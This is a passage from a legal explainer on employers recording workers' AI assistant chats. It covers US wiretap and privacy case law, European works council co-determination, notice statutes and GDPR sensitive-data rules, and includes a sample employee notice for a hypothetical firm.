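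Copilot's hidden copy is closer to the forwarded emails, because Microsoft makes it before the worker sees the answer. An investigator's search months later is more like the visit to the pilot's website. The firm would be unwise to rely on that difference when it could ask for consent.

The Wiretap Act also exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a caller objected that RingCentral's telephone service used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026, finding that the analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold as an "AI-powered business communications platform". *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) notes that the judge distinguished cases in which a company had used intercepted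 messages for a separate purpose, such as targeted advertising. The exemption covers communications providers, so it is a weaker defence for a vendor that supplies a chatbot for another company's website. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* (*New York Law Journal*, August 2026) reports that courts have been sceptical of such vendors.

The Stored Communications Act separately restricts what a vendor may hand over. An employer that ran its own mail server could usually search it. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court allowed an insurance company to read an agent's stored emails because the company provided the email service. With a cloud assistant, the vendor provides the service, so the employer has to ask the vendor for the text.

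A California police department asked its pager company for transcripts of officers' messages. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), an appeals court held that the company broke the Stored Communications Act by supplying them, because the department paid for the service but had neither sent nor received the messages. The US Supreme Court later overturned the ruling on the constitutional claims against the department, but left the ruling against the pager company in place.

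The pager company lost because the court classed it as an "electronic communication service" rather than a "remote computing service", which stores or processes customers' data and may release that data with the subscriber's consent. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies count as one or both, and notes that critics have long considered the distinction unworkable. An employer can avoid the question by getting the worker to agree that the vendor may release the chats.

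### California and the vendor as eavesdropper

California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Section 631 covers outsiders who read messages in transit, and section 632 covers recording a confidential communication, even by a participant. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) reports that victims can claim $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more, without proving harm.

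Most recent cases have depended on whether the AI vendor is an outsider. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that some judges ask whether the vendor is an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder. Others apply a stricter "capability" test, which asks only whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge applied the capability test to Google's AI for call centres and refused to dismiss the claim. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected Google's argument that it had not trained its model on the data. Google had also argued that its contracts barred it from using calls without its customers' permission.

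Later rulings followed the same approach. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), the plaintiff called Domino's Pizza and gave a credit card number to an AI assistant without knowing that another company ran it. In *Valencia v. Invoca* (2025), a vendor's software analysed customers' calls and turned them into searchable transcripts.

The case closest to office life involves Otter.ai, which records and transcribes online meetings. Otter argued that it was only serving the account holder or host. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed, including those under the federal Wiretap Act. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used the conversations to develop its own models. But several plaintiffs had not adequately shown that they could reasonably expect privacy, according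 to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

In these early rulings, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Defendants have sometimes done better after courts considered the evidence. Loring and colleagues report that in *Gutierrez v. Converse* the federal appeals court for California upheld a judgment for the company because the ability to intercept was not enough without evidence of interception. Stiehl, Canter and Ferver (2025), in *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation*, attribute the mixed results in chatbot cases to a lack of guidance from appeals courts.

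An employer can reduce the risk with a contract that forbids the vendor from training on staff chats, but this may not be enough under the capability test. Vendors also use some workplace data, such as Copilot's Bing queries and the feedback workers send to Google, for their own purposes. A lawyer trying to show that a vendor has an independent purpose would probably start with these uses.

Users have also sued over chatbots. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss one claim, arguing that the user had accepted terms disclosing that prompts might be shared with third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In another case, a judge dismissed a claim that Google used Gemini to track people's email, chats and video calls because the plaintiffs were too vague about which data Google accessed, but let them try again, according to Law360's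 *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

In August 2026, California's legislature unanimously passed Senate Bill 690 to curb lawsuits over website tracking. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) reports that the bill would leave sections 631 and 632 untouched.

The invented firm has no office in California, but it may have customers there. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied California's consent rule to a brokerage that recorded calls with Californian clients from an office in Georgia. If the New York office uses an assistant to transcribe a meeting with a customer in San Diego, the customer also needs to agree. Logging typed chats may be easier to defend under section 632, because a California appeals court held in *People v. Nakai* (2010) that someone chatting online could not reasonably expect the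 chat to go unrecorded.

### Norway, where notice is not enough

An employer in New York can usually monitor staff if it gives them enough warning, but in Norway warning is not enough. Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, and a 2018 regulation on employers' access to electronic material also bans employers from monitoring how workers use electronic equipment, including the internet. The only exceptions are for running the firm's computer network and for finding or clearing up security breaches in it.

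If the invented firm opened an office in Oslo, it could probably search prompts for leaked passwords under the security exception. It could not score workers' productivity from their chats, even if it explained the plan clearly. It also could not ask them to sign away their protection, because the regulation overrides instructions and agreements that leave workers worse off. Even a weekly table of how often each person used the assistant would be hard to justify, because checking whether licences are worth the money is neither network administration nor security.

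The regulation has separate rules for opening a particular worker's stored material, including mailboxes and personal areas on the firm's network. Any sensible reading would include Copilot's hidden mailbox folder. The employer may open this material if it needs to for daily operations or another legitimate interest, or if it has good reason to suspect a serious breach of duty. As far as possible, it must tell the worker first, let them comment, and let them attend with a representative. A Norwegian manager could therefore retrieve a client's draft contract from the chats of a colleague who was off sick, but could not browse those chats every week.

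### What different notice laws require

*Bărbulescu* made whether workers were warned in advance one of the factors that European courts must examine. Statutes set more detailed notice duties, and these vary widely in how much employers must tell workers.

| Law | When the employer gives notice | What workers learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 13 | When it collects the data | Purpose, legal ground, recipients, storage period and rights |
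| New York | On hiring, plus a posted notice | That it may monitor calls, email and internet use at any time |
| Connecticut | Before monitoring, plus a posted notice | Which types of monitoring may occur |
| Delaware | Once, with acknowledgement, or on each day of use | That it monitors calls, email or internet use |
| Maine | Before surveillance starts, then every year | That it uses surveillance |
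| California | At or before collection | Categories of data, purposes, storage periods and any sale or sharing |
| Ontario | Within 30 days of adopting a policy or hiring a worker | How, when and why it monitors |
| New South Wales | Usually 14 days before monitoring | Type, method, start date, frequency and duration |

Article 13 is the most demanding of these. A firm relying on legitimate interests must name them, and it must tell workers about transfers outside the EU or UK and about their right to complain to a regulator. It must also explain any new purpose before using the chats for it. Article 14 imposes similar duties toward people whose data the firm gets from someone else, such as a customer a worker mentions in a prompt. Because the firm is exempt where telling them would take disproportionate effort, it does not have to write to everyone named in a chat, but it should at least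 describe the practice in its public privacy notice.

New York's section 52-c, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*2*, does not mention AI, but it covers internet usage, which includes prompts to a cloud assistant. Each new worker must acknowledge the notice in writing or electronically. The statute exempts systems that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, do not target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the computers. A spam filter would qualify, but the password check might not, because it reads the content of prompts and can lead the security team to a named worker.

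Only New York's attorney general can enforce the section. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. It is unclear from the text whether an employer that fails to warn 1,000 people commits one offence, with a maximum penalty of $500, or 1,000 offences, with a maximum of almost $3 million.

Connecticut has the same scale of penalties, but lets an employer monitor without notice if it reasonably suspects illegal conduct or a hostile workplace and expects to find evidence. Delaware's penalty is $100 per violation. Like New York, both states mainly require employers to disclose the monitoring.

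Maine is the newest addition. Its surveillance bill, LD 61, became law on January 11, 2026 without the governor's signature, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). It took effect on July 29, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*. Employers must also tell job applicants about surveillance when interviewing them. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as also covering the type of data and the purpose, but the legislature's summary mentions only the fact of surveillance.

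Besides requiring notice, LD 61 bans audiovisual monitoring in workers' homes and private cars unless the job requires it, with an exception for personal care services. It also lets workers refuse to install apps on their own devices that collect data for surveillance. A worker in Maine could therefore decline to put an assistant on a private phone if the firm wanted it there to record the chats. Penalties run from $100 to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act themselves, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

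Ontario requires employers with at least 25 workers to have a written policy, but its rule does not restrict how they use the information they gather. The New South Wales Workplace Surveillance Act is stricter. It defines computer surveillance to include recording a computer's input and output, which fits a chat log well. Employers must follow a computer surveillance policy that workers can reasonably be assumed to know and understand, and they need a magistrate's permission for secret surveillance.

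California comes closest to the European approach. Its main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has applied fully to workers' data since January 1, 2023, when a temporary exemption ended. It covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, including one for annual revenue. Besides requiring notice, it limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and gives workers rights to see, correct and, with exceptions, delete their data. A New York manager who moved to San Diego and worked from home would gain these rights.

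Regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 also affect scoring. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer workers' performance from systematic observation. If software replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions such as promotion or dismissal, the regulations require advance notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Businesses already using such software have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

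### A notice for the New York office

New York's section 52-c requires employers to give workers a warning that is hardly more informative than "We may monitor company systems." The warning lists more technologies and adds that monitoring may happen at any time. An employer can therefore comply while its workers still believe that deleting a chat erases it.

This kind of wording is also a poor basis for consent under wiretap law. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* warns that generic "may be monitored" disclaimers will likely fail. Companies that defeated claims by showing consent had typically named the vendor, explained what it might do with the data, and obtained agreement before recording. Those cases mostly involved customers and website visitors. A court might more readily find that a worker who signed a policy had agreed to it, but a clear notice is still worth giving because it costs the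 employer almost nothing.

Suppose the New York office uses Copilot with the password plan, keeping chats for three days and metadata for six months. Its notice could read as follows.

> **What we record when you use the AI assistant**
>
> (The warning from section 52-c goes here, word for word.) Microsoft runs the assistant for us. We keep your prompts, the answers and the files you attach for three days. For six months we also keep a log of when you used the assistant and the names of the files it opened. If you delete a chat, it disappears from your screen, but we keep our copy until the three days are up. We may have to keep it longer if there is a legal dispute. Software checks every prompt for passwords. If it finds one, our security team will see it and ask you to change it. The team opens the rest of a chat only to investigate a specific security problem or legal claim. Managers cannot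 browse your chats, and we do not use them to score your work. The assistant may send search terms to Bing, which Microsoft handles under its own terms. We ask you not to use the assistant for private medical or legal questions. This notice does not limit your right to discuss pay or working conditions with colleagues. By signing, you confirm that you have read this notice, and you agree to this recording and to Microsoft giving us the records.

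The promises in this notice bind the firm in practice, so the security team has to configure the software to keep them. If Copilot still held a chat after two weeks, or a manager could search for it, the firm would be better off with the vague version, because a notice that gives false reassurance is worse evidence of workers' consent than one that gives no reassurance. The sentence about pay reflects American labour law, which protects workers who discuss their working conditions together.

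A vague notice also leaves out where the data goes. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes a university investigation that found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. A worker told only that "we may monitor systems" would assume that the data stays with the IT department.

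For the Munich, Milan and London offices, the firm would have to add its legal ground, its safeguards for data sent abroad, and workers' rights to object and complain. It should remove the agreement at the end, which might mislead workers into thinking the recording depends on their consent. It could instead ask them to acknowledge receipt.

The New York office should collect workers' signatures before it switches the assistant on. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a visitor to an insurance website accepted a privacy policy only after typing in personal details, and the appeals court held that this was not consent to the earlier recording. The firm could lock the assistant until the worker has signed. The customer in San Diego has signed nothing, so the firm also needs to ask separately for the customer's consent before the assistant starts transcribing.

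## Consulting or bargaining with workers' representatives

The hypothetical firm needs the works council's agreement before it can switch the assistant on in Munich, even if its notice to workers there meets every legal requirement. In Milan, it may need an agreement with union representatives. In London, it can usually decide alone, and so can the New York office unless a union represents its staff. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the US National Labor Relations Board held that an employer had to bargain with its union before installing hidden cameras, and the same reasoning probably covers chat logs.

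An employer that only has to consult workers' representatives must listen to them, but can then go ahead with the logging. If it needs their agreement, they can hold out for changes, such as a ban on using chats to judge anyone's performance.

### Germany's capacity test

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees". The courts apply this to any equipment objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a 2026 guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues. The rule can therefore cover a chatbot bought for drafting emails, which a literal reading would exclude. The guide was published by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, which would prefer a narrower rule.

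In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied this test to headsets that workers used to talk to one another, some because they had to and others by choice. The court held that the system could monitor workers even though it did not record what they said. According to the law firm Loschelder (2024), the judges defined monitoring as collecting information about behaviour or performance and, as a rule, recording it so that someone can look at it later. A chat log fits that definition better than the headset system does because it records what workers say.

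The local works council lost anyway, because the right belonged to the company's central works council. An employer with several German sites and a single Microsoft account should therefore find out early which council it has to negotiate with.

Not all software that processes workers' data meets the test. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017), an employer used software to compare its workers' names with EU anti-terrorism lists. The works council had no say under no. 6 because a match would reveal nothing about how anyone behaved at work. That reasoning doesn't exempt the invented firm's password check, because a match there shows that a particular worker pasted a password into a prompt.

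Employers' own advisers mostly accept that AI assistants fall under the rule. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, applies it to any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, from the law firm CMS, gives the example of Copilot writing meeting minutes that would show who said what. CMS advises employers to work out which checks the software makes possible and which they want to use.

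### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

The best-known German ruling on AI assistants favoured the employer. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), published guidelines on its intranet that allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Use was voluntary, and staff who wanted to use the tools had to open and pay for private accounts and access them through a web browser.

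The group works council, which represents workers across a group of companies, considered this a gross violation of its rights. It asked the employer to block ChatGPT and forbid its use. When the employer refused, the council applied to the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction. The court rejected the application on January 16, 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24).

The court's main reason was that the employer had no access to the accounts. The employer did not know who had used ChatGPT, when, for how long or for what purpose, according to the law blog Employment Law Worldview. A duty to disclose AI-assisted work made no difference, because the employer would learn about it from the worker and not from the software. The browser kept records that could show someone had visited ChatGPT, and the court accepted that these might count as monitoring. But the two sides already had an agreement on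 browsers, according to Schulke and Papke in *Germany*, an article by lawyers who obtained the ruling.

The works council had also relied on two other parts of section 87(1). One covers rules about orderly conduct in the workplace, but the court classed the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's agreement. The other covers health protection, and the court found no concrete danger to anyone's mental health. The judges added that section 90 of the Act requires an employer to tell the works council about planned AI systems and discuss them with it, but that a breach of this duty would not have justified an injunction.

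This decision helps the invented firm very little, because the firm provides the accounts and can search them. Both commentaries expect a different result in that situation. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) likewise contrasts the case with UHHGPT, a chatbot that the University of Hamburg itself provides. No German court appears to have ruled since on chat logs from company accounts, but after the headset decision an employer would struggle to argue that storing and searching workers' questions does not enable it to monitor the workers.

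The Hamburg ruling also gives employers an awkward incentive to send staff to private accounts, which avoids co-determination but leaves employers with the least control over their own secrets. Some employers' associations advise against this. bayme vbm's *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a model agreement for Bavarian metal and electrical companies, lists the public version of ChatGPT as a forbidden tool.

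### What a German works council can insist on

In Munich, the firm has to inform the works council while it is still planning and hand over the documents it has, though it does not have to write new ones. The council can call in an outside expert, and the law treats an expert as necessary whenever AI is involved, even if the council already knows the subject. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the scope and the cost to the firm. Gehrmann and colleagues mention €833 a day, a figure from the documents accompanying the legislation, as a starting point for negotiation.

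If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces the agreement. The works council therefore has no permanent veto, but the firm cannot lawfully start logging until it has an agreement or a decision.

On December 5, 2024, the regional labour court in Hesse limited what the works council can win this way, holding that works councils have no enforceable right of co-determination over data protection (5 TaBV 4/24). Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination in Data Protection* (2025) reports that the case began with a dispute over whether a committee's decision on a new IT system was valid. Gehrmann and colleagues apply the ruling to deletion periods and rules on where data is stored, both of which works councils often ask for.

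Data protection and monitoring are hard to separate in practice. A deletion period protects data, but it also limits how much monitoring is possible, since nobody can judge a year's work from chats that are deleted after three days. The Munich council could present a short period as a limit on monitoring and see whether the committee accepts that. It can also point out that the GDPR limits storage with or without an agreement. The firm can still offer a deletion period voluntarily, which may be the easiest way to reach a deal quickly.

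If the firm starts logging without an agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the council can have the unlawful situation ended but cannot have its consequences undone. The council could therefore get the recording switched off, but a worker who had already received a formal warning because of a chat would probably have to challenge it separately.

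### Model agreements from both sides

*Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) contains a model agreement written at a centre that Ruhr University Bochum runs with the union IG Metall. The bayme vbm text is a template for employers, with many blanks to fill in. The Bitkom guide discusses possible clauses but does not supply a finished contract.

| Issue | Ranft and Wannöffel | bayme vbm | Gehrmann and colleagues |
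|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance | Banned, as are appraisals and warnings based on the data | A ban is one optional example | The employer could promise not to evaluate stored inputs |
| Permitted purposes | Six, including security, fixing errors and legal duties to keep records | Blank, but "IT security" alone is too vague | A specific purpose is a possible clause |
| Access | Authorised people only, with a written record each time | Attached to job roles, with details left open | Access rights are a possible clause |
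| Data collected in breach | Nobody may use it as evidence, and the employer must delete it | No clause | A ban on evidence would be invalid |
| Starting to use a system | After a joint review, with a pilot of up to three months if needed | Provisional use can begin during negotiations | Fast approval for low-risk systems |

The Bochum model would clearly forbid the invented firm's productivity scores, and it appears to allow the password check. But its sections on performance monitoring and data protection contradict each other, and anyone who copies the model should fix this first. The performance monitoring section permits the use of collected data only for planning the AI system and controlling its time and costs, while the data protection section also permits use for security. A security team looking into a leaked password could therefore comply with the data protection section and still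 breach the one on performance monitoring.

One of the six purposes is also very broad. It lets the employer check whether workers comply with works agreements and the law, which could justify searching chats for almost any kind of misconduct. The ban on warnings would stop the employer from acting on much of what it found, but by then someone would already have read the chats. The Munich council would do better to name the specific checks it accepts.

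The model gives the works council some means of enforcing these promises. The council can check compliance at any time, put questions that system administrators must answer, and bring in the data protection officer. Gehrmann and colleagues see little need for such clauses, because the law already lets a works council supervise its agreements and, in principle, see log data. But the council must also respect data protection, so it should not read the chats when checking who opened them.

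The clause on evidence may protect workers less than it appears to. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2023 Federal Labour Court judgment that a works agreement cannot validly ban the use of evidence in court, although a breach of data protection law itself can sometimes keep evidence out.

The most contentious clause in the bayme vbm template allows the employer to introduce a system or an update provisionally while negotiations continue. The template offers alternatives, such as deadlines or a conciliation procedure, but in its standard form the clause removes most of the works council's bargaining power, because the firm would have little reason to finish negotiating once it was logging. The standard clause may also be invalid. A works council can agree to a trial, but German courts do not allow it to leave a matter under co-determination entirely to the employer.

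Updates to assistants matter because vendors keep adding features that create new records. Under the bayme vbm template, the employer must tell the works council about new modules but not about updates that only improve security or stability. The parties need a new agreement when an update fundamentally changes something subject to co-determination. If Copilot did not store memories about workers when the parties signed, adding that feature should meet this condition.

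Gehrmann and colleagues describe a quicker, traffic-light procedure. The employer need only inform the works council before introducing a "green" system. A "yellow" system needs approval from an AI committee, and a "red" one needs it from the central works council. This could save both sides a lot of time, provided that they classify each system's recording as well as its AI. For example, an otherwise harmless translation tool should not count as green if it keeps every sentence for a year.

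The guide also recommends that employers negotiate an agreement covering a whole platform, such as Microsoft 365, so that an AI component added later usually needs no separate agreement. This argument is weak for chat logs. An agreement made before Copilot may have covered emails and files thoroughly, but its negotiators had no chance to consider a record of everything that workers ask a chatbot.

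### Italy, the Netherlands and France

Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute covers equipment that can be used to monitor workers remotely. An employer may install such equipment only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property, and must first reach an agreement with the workplace's union representatives. If the representatives refuse, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for permission instead.

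Since a reform in 2015, employers have not needed an agreement for tools that workers use to do their jobs. The assistant itself looks like such a tool. But the Milan worker described earlier could have written the request for shorter hours without a hidden copy in the log, so the firm cannot safely assume that the exemption covers the log.

Italy's data protection authority made a similar distinction for email in 2024. It treated the technical logs needed to run a mail system as part of the tool if the employer kept them briefly, with 21 days as a guide. Employers that kept them longer generally had to follow the Article 4 procedure. Chats reveal far more than email metadata, so the Milan office should get an agreement if it wants to keep the text of chats for any length of time. Whether or not the exemption applies, the employer may use the information only if it has told workers how it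 carries out checks and has complied with data protection law.

The Dutch rule is closer to the German one and in one respect stronger. Article 27 of the Works Councils Act requires employers to get the council's consent for systems suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance, and for rules on handling workers' personal data. A Dutch council can therefore refuse a deletion period it considers too long, while the Hesse court denied German councils an enforceable say on data protection.

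A Dutch employer that fails to get its works council's consent can ask a court for permission. The court grants it if the council's refusal was unreasonable or if the employer has compelling organisational, economic or social reasons. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council can void the decision by objecting in writing within a month.

In France, a company with at least 50 workers must inform and consult its elected social and economic committee before it introduces new technology or a method of monitoring staff. The committee usually has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. After that, the employer may go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

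On February 14, 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee of workers' representatives. The company had presented the tools to the committee but began a pilot before the consultation was over. It argued that the pilot was only an experiment. The judge found that the staff concerned had already been using the tools, at least in part, for several months, and treated the pilot as the first stage of the roll-out.

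The reasoning should not prevent every test. The committee can still influence the real decision if five volunteers try an assistant on invented documents and the firm deletes everything afterwards. But if the whole legal department uses it on clients' files, the firm has started to depend on the tool and has already collected the records the committee is supposed to discuss.

### Britain's three options

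British employers have no general duty to consult before they start monitoring. They must consult on some health and safety matters, and in larger organisations 2% of the workforce can ask for a formal arrangement to be informed and consulted. The government's published plan for employment law went much further, promising that new surveillance technology would be subject to consultation and negotiation, "with a view to agreement", with unions or elected staff representatives.

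The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation, which ran from July 8 to September 30, treated that promise as one of three options.

A statutory code of practice would set out how employers should introduce monitoring. Workers could not sue over a breach of the code alone. But if a worker won a claim such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could increase the compensation by up to 25%, or £5,000 on an award of £20,000. A worker who still had a job and only disliked the logging would get no compensation.

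The second option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate, which would require an act of Parliament and take the longest to introduce. Employers would have to take representatives' views seriously, but could normally go ahead without their agreement. The government worries about when the duty would apply, because firms often bring in monitoring gradually through pilots and updates. British law already has a similar duty for redundancies, but those are usually a single event.

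The government could also publish guidance with no legal force, or do nothing. Guidance is quick to update and cheap for employers, but according to the consultation paper, it would do least to change employers who already ignore the rules.

The paper's evidence leaves it unclear how common monitoring is. It compares a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations actively monitored digital activity, with 2023 research that found one in five did. Estimates since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, partly because researchers define monitoring differently.

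It is also unclear how well any of the options would fit chat logs. The government's definition covers digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers and their activities, which is broad enough to include an assistant that logs chats. But its examples are mostly tools such as location trackers, keystroke loggers and cameras. An employer could claim that it bought an assistant for drafting and that the log is a side effect. Under Germany's capacity test, that argument fails, and a British duty would need a similar test.

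The government promised a response but gave no date. Until the law changes, the London office can lawfully switch on logging without negotiating with anyone, as long as it complies with data protection and interception law. Consulting workers would still be sensible, because they may know, for example, that a team handles medical complaints and that its prompts will be full of patients' details.

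### What the EU may add

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it does not require their agreement. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with the earliest now due to apply from December 2, 2027.

An assistant that only helps with drafting would not normally count as high-risk. The productivity plan probably would, because Gehrmann and colleagues expect the category to cover AI that analyses emails or log files to check workers' performance. The invented firm might therefore have no duty under Article 26(7) when it introduces the assistant, but acquire one when it starts using a second program to analyse the log.

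The European Parliament called for broader rules in December 2025. It wants employers to consult workers before introducing or updating algorithmic management systems that directly affect pay, appraisal, working conditions, task allocation or working time. The European Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the Commission intended to consult unions and employers' organisations in two stages during 2026 and to publish a proposal by the end of the year. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a text, so workers are unlikely to gain new rights from the act soon. Even the consultation duty that the Parliament wants might not cover a log kept purely for security.

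### Delay and protection

Employers complain most about the time that co-determination takes. Simmons & Simmons write that works councils' demands on data protection can significantly delay new IT systems and cost employers a lot of money. The complaint has some force for AI, since a product can change considerably during negotiations. Bitkom (2023) therefore asked the German parliament to limit no. 6 to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance.

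That change would remove the works council's protection when it is most useful. The capacity test gives the council a say before the employer starts recording chats. Once the employer has a year of them, a manager only needs to run a search, and the council might not find out until someone has lost a promotion.

Employers have a better argument against councils using this right as leverage. DGB Bildungswerk (2025), the training body of the German trade union confederation, recommends this tactic in slides for public-sector staff councils, which have a similar right over monitoring. It says the council should negotiate job protection and training into the same agreement, since the employer may not introduce the system until it signs. An employer could reasonably object that neither has much to do with surveillance. For staff, however, the issues belong together because the same software may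 both record their work and replace part of it.

Another argument for involving workers is that it may make them more willing to accept AI. Ranft and Wannöffel cite survey research by Martin Krzywdzinski and Philip Wotschack, which found that management and works councils dealt with AI cooperatively in about half of the German workplaces surveyed. Workers there were more willing to accept the technology. But these workplaces were mostly larger ones in fields such as IT and finance, while the half with more conflict had more small manufacturers and transport companies. The survey therefore does not prove that cooperation caused the difference, because office staff at a software company may well like AI more than warehouse workers do, whatever the works council does.

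The employer controls much of the delay. The works council has good reason to fight over each detail if the invented firm proposes to keep every chat for a year "for business purposes", but it has far less to argue about if the firm proposes to check prompts for passwords and delete them after three days.

### Signs that consultation came too late

Outsiders can often judge a consultation by comparing dates. If the firm had already bought licences for all 5,000 workers when the Munich council received its first documents, the council could probably influence the settings but had little say in the choice of product. It is also a warning sign if the firm completed its impact assessment before asking the representatives for their views.

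A pilot deserves suspicion if it has no end date, covers a whole department or uses real work. The Bochum model limits pilots to three months, allows one extension of up to three more months if both sides agree, and requires a joint review at the end. If a pilot has no such limits, it can become normal operation without anyone deciding that it should.

Assistants such as Claude can also log conversations by default, so a firm that gives staff access while still discussing retention with the works council can end up storing their conversations before reaching an agreement. It should negotiate the settings first, or at least choose the shortest available storage period until talks end.

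The documents can show that a consultation was late or superficial. A presentation that shows how well the assistant summarises contracts but omits the hidden mailbox copy and the audit log does not give the council the information it needs. The council should ask who can search the text and whether those searches are recorded.

Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026) advises companies to assess the works council's involvement early. For the Munich office, that means before signing the contract, because the council may want something that Claude cannot easily do, such as apply a retention period to Munich alone. The firm should find that out before it puts all its offices into a single Claude organisation.

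## Protecting talk about unions, wrongdoing, health and legal advice

Suppose the invented firm has finished negotiating and now runs the password plan, which stores every chat for three days. In the first week, a worker in New York asks the assistant to draft a union leaflet. A worker in Milan asks how to report a supplier that fakes invoices. A worker in Munich describes an illness and asks how to explain a long absence to the team. A worker in London, who suspects they were denied a promotion because of racism, asks for help preparing a claim against the firm.

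The firm now holds all of these prompts, though none contains a password. Labour law mainly limits what the firm may do with them, by forbidding it to spy on union activity or punish people who report wrongdoing. For some subjects, the GDPR also restricts whether the firm may hold the text at all.

### Sensitive data that nobody asked for

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, which Baker McKenzie quotes in a note on recent case law, includes health, trade union membership, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and racial or ethnic origin. It could cover the illness, a similar leaflet written in Munich or Milan, and the discrimination claim. The list doesn't cover the question about invoices, but if the question names a suspect, it may fall under Article 10, which restricts the processing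 of data about criminal offences.

Most logging relies on the ground of legitimate interests, which is not one of the exceptions, so the firm needs a second justification, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law or a legal claim. None of these suits a password check, because workers can rarely consent freely, no employment statute requires the firm to store prompts, and there is no claim to defend at this stage.

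In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that the prohibition applies whether or not the company meant to collect sensitive data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. Chat logs almost always mix the two in this way.

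Information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly can also be protected. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption register, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy on Amazon as health data. The file name "oncology appointment" in an audit log would probably qualify too, so a firm that keeps only metadata may still hold health data.

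A strict reading of these rulings would make almost every company mailbox unlawful, since most contain somebody's diagnosis. The best argument for a softer reading is *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court did not expect a search engine to vet every page in advance and let it deal with sensitive results when the person concerned complained. But a search engine indexes pages that others have published, whereas an employer chooses to record its own staff. A court would probably excuse a stray diagnosis in a three-day security log more readily than one in a year-long archive. An employer that then searches the log for "diagnosis" can no longer claim that it is collecting health data by accident.

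### A union leaflet in New York

The National Labor Relations Act protects the New York worker, although the GDPR does not. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to organise, bargain collectively and act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act does not cover supervisors, so it would not protect a manager who drafted the same leaflet.

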